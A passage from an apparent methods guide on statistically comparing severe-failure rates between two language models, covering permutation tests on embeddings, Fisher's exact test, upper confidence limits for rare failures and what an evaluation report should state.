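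Higher criticism doesn't help much when differences are extremely rare. In Donoho and Kipnis's theory for large tables with high counts, it beats a test based on the smallest p-value only if more than about N^(1/4) categories differ, which is ten for 10,000 prompts. They say that no test based on these p-values can do better when counts are high, but that nobody has proved this for low counts, which are more typical of severe failures. If both models almost never fail on the other prompts, comparing total failures is simpler and usually more powerful.

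### Testing for any change in behaviour

The tests above need a severity score. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Paulius Rauba, Qiyao Wei and Mihaela van der Schaar, instead tests whether the meaning of a model's answers has changed in any way. To compare two models on one prompt:

1. Sample several outputs from each model.
2. Turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the similarity between pairs of outputs.
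3. Measure how far the similarities between A's outputs and B's differ from the similarities among A's own outputs.
4. Shuffle the model labels many times and repeat step 3 each time to get a p-value.

Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4. Only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M differed significantly, each with p = 0.02. A poster for *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* gives the other p-values, including 0.10 for GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. After a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons, even the two smallest p-values would be 0.16.

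The result also depends on how the test measures similarity. In one experiment, telling a model to act as a comedian had no significant effect on its answers when similarity was measured with one embedding model, but the p-value was below 0.001 with three others.

A larger problem for safety testing is that a change in meaning isn't necessarily harmful, and one severe answer in 50 would hardly affect the similarities. The evaluator can keep the shuffling but compare severity scores rather than similarities. If the scores are yes-or-no and the statistic is the number of failures, this is Fisher's exact test.

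### Reporting a non-significant result

GPT-2's p-value of 0.10 is not evidence that it answers like GPT-4. Rauba and colleagues say that failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't mean two models have the same output distribution. An evaluator with a non-significant result should report the largest difference consistent with the data.

For rare failures, the most useful figure is an upper confidence limit on the share of prompts on which only B fails severely. The 95% limit is the rate at which an evaluation would find as few failures as it did, or fewer, only 5% of the time. Suppose B fails alone on three prompts and A never does:

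| Prompts | One-sided p | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.77% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.08% |

The p-value is the same in every row, but the first result is compatible with only B failing on one prompt in 13, while the last limits that rate to less than one in 1,000. The limit also applies to the gap between the two models' failure rates, because the gap is the rate at which only B fails minus the rate at which only A fails.

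To claim that B is acceptably close to A, an evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the upper limit is below it. For a gap of 1%, this takes about 300 prompts if B never fails a prompt that A passes, and about 770 if it does so three times. The limit assumes independent prompts drawn from the set that matters, so an evaluator with clustered prompts should count clusters rather than prompts. It also covers only failures that the judge catches. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, a limit of 0.77% becomes about 0.96%.

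The same reasoning applies to a single prompt. If B has no failures in 20 new outputs on a flagged prompt, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 14%. The evaluator can report that the failure didn't recur, but 20 outputs aren't enough to conclude that it was a fluke.

### What a report should state

A reader should be able to recalculate the main result and see which choices could have changed it. A report should therefore state:

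- The model versions, the sampling settings, the number of outputs per prompt and any filters that were active.
- Where the prompts came from, what wider set they represent, which prompts the evaluator left out and what counts as one independent pair.
- The severity scale, the threshold, the test and its direction, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the scores.
- The number of severe differences against each model. Six against B and none against A is more informative than a p-value of 0.016 alone.
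- The size of the difference with a confidence interval, or an upper limit if the result isn't significant.
- The judge's error rates for each model separately, and how many outputs people reviewed without knowing which model wrote them. Crayton recommends checking the judge on matched cases from both sides of the comparison, and warns that a sample made up mostly of difficult outputs can misrepresent its accuracy.
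- Every comparison the evaluator ran, including those that found nothing.
- For each prompt named as a problem, the number of failures by each model in new outputs and the correction for multiple tests.

For the running example, with hypothetical results from the retest, a short version could read:

On 100 prompts written for this test, B alone produced a severe output on six and A alone on none (exact one-sided p = 0.016). The 95% interval for B's rate is 2.2% to 12.6%. We then sampled 20 new outputs per model on each of the six prompts. A produced no severe outputs. B produced at least seven on each of four prompts, and each of these differences is significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. B produced one on the fifth prompt and none on the sixth, so we can't tell whether the models differ on those two.
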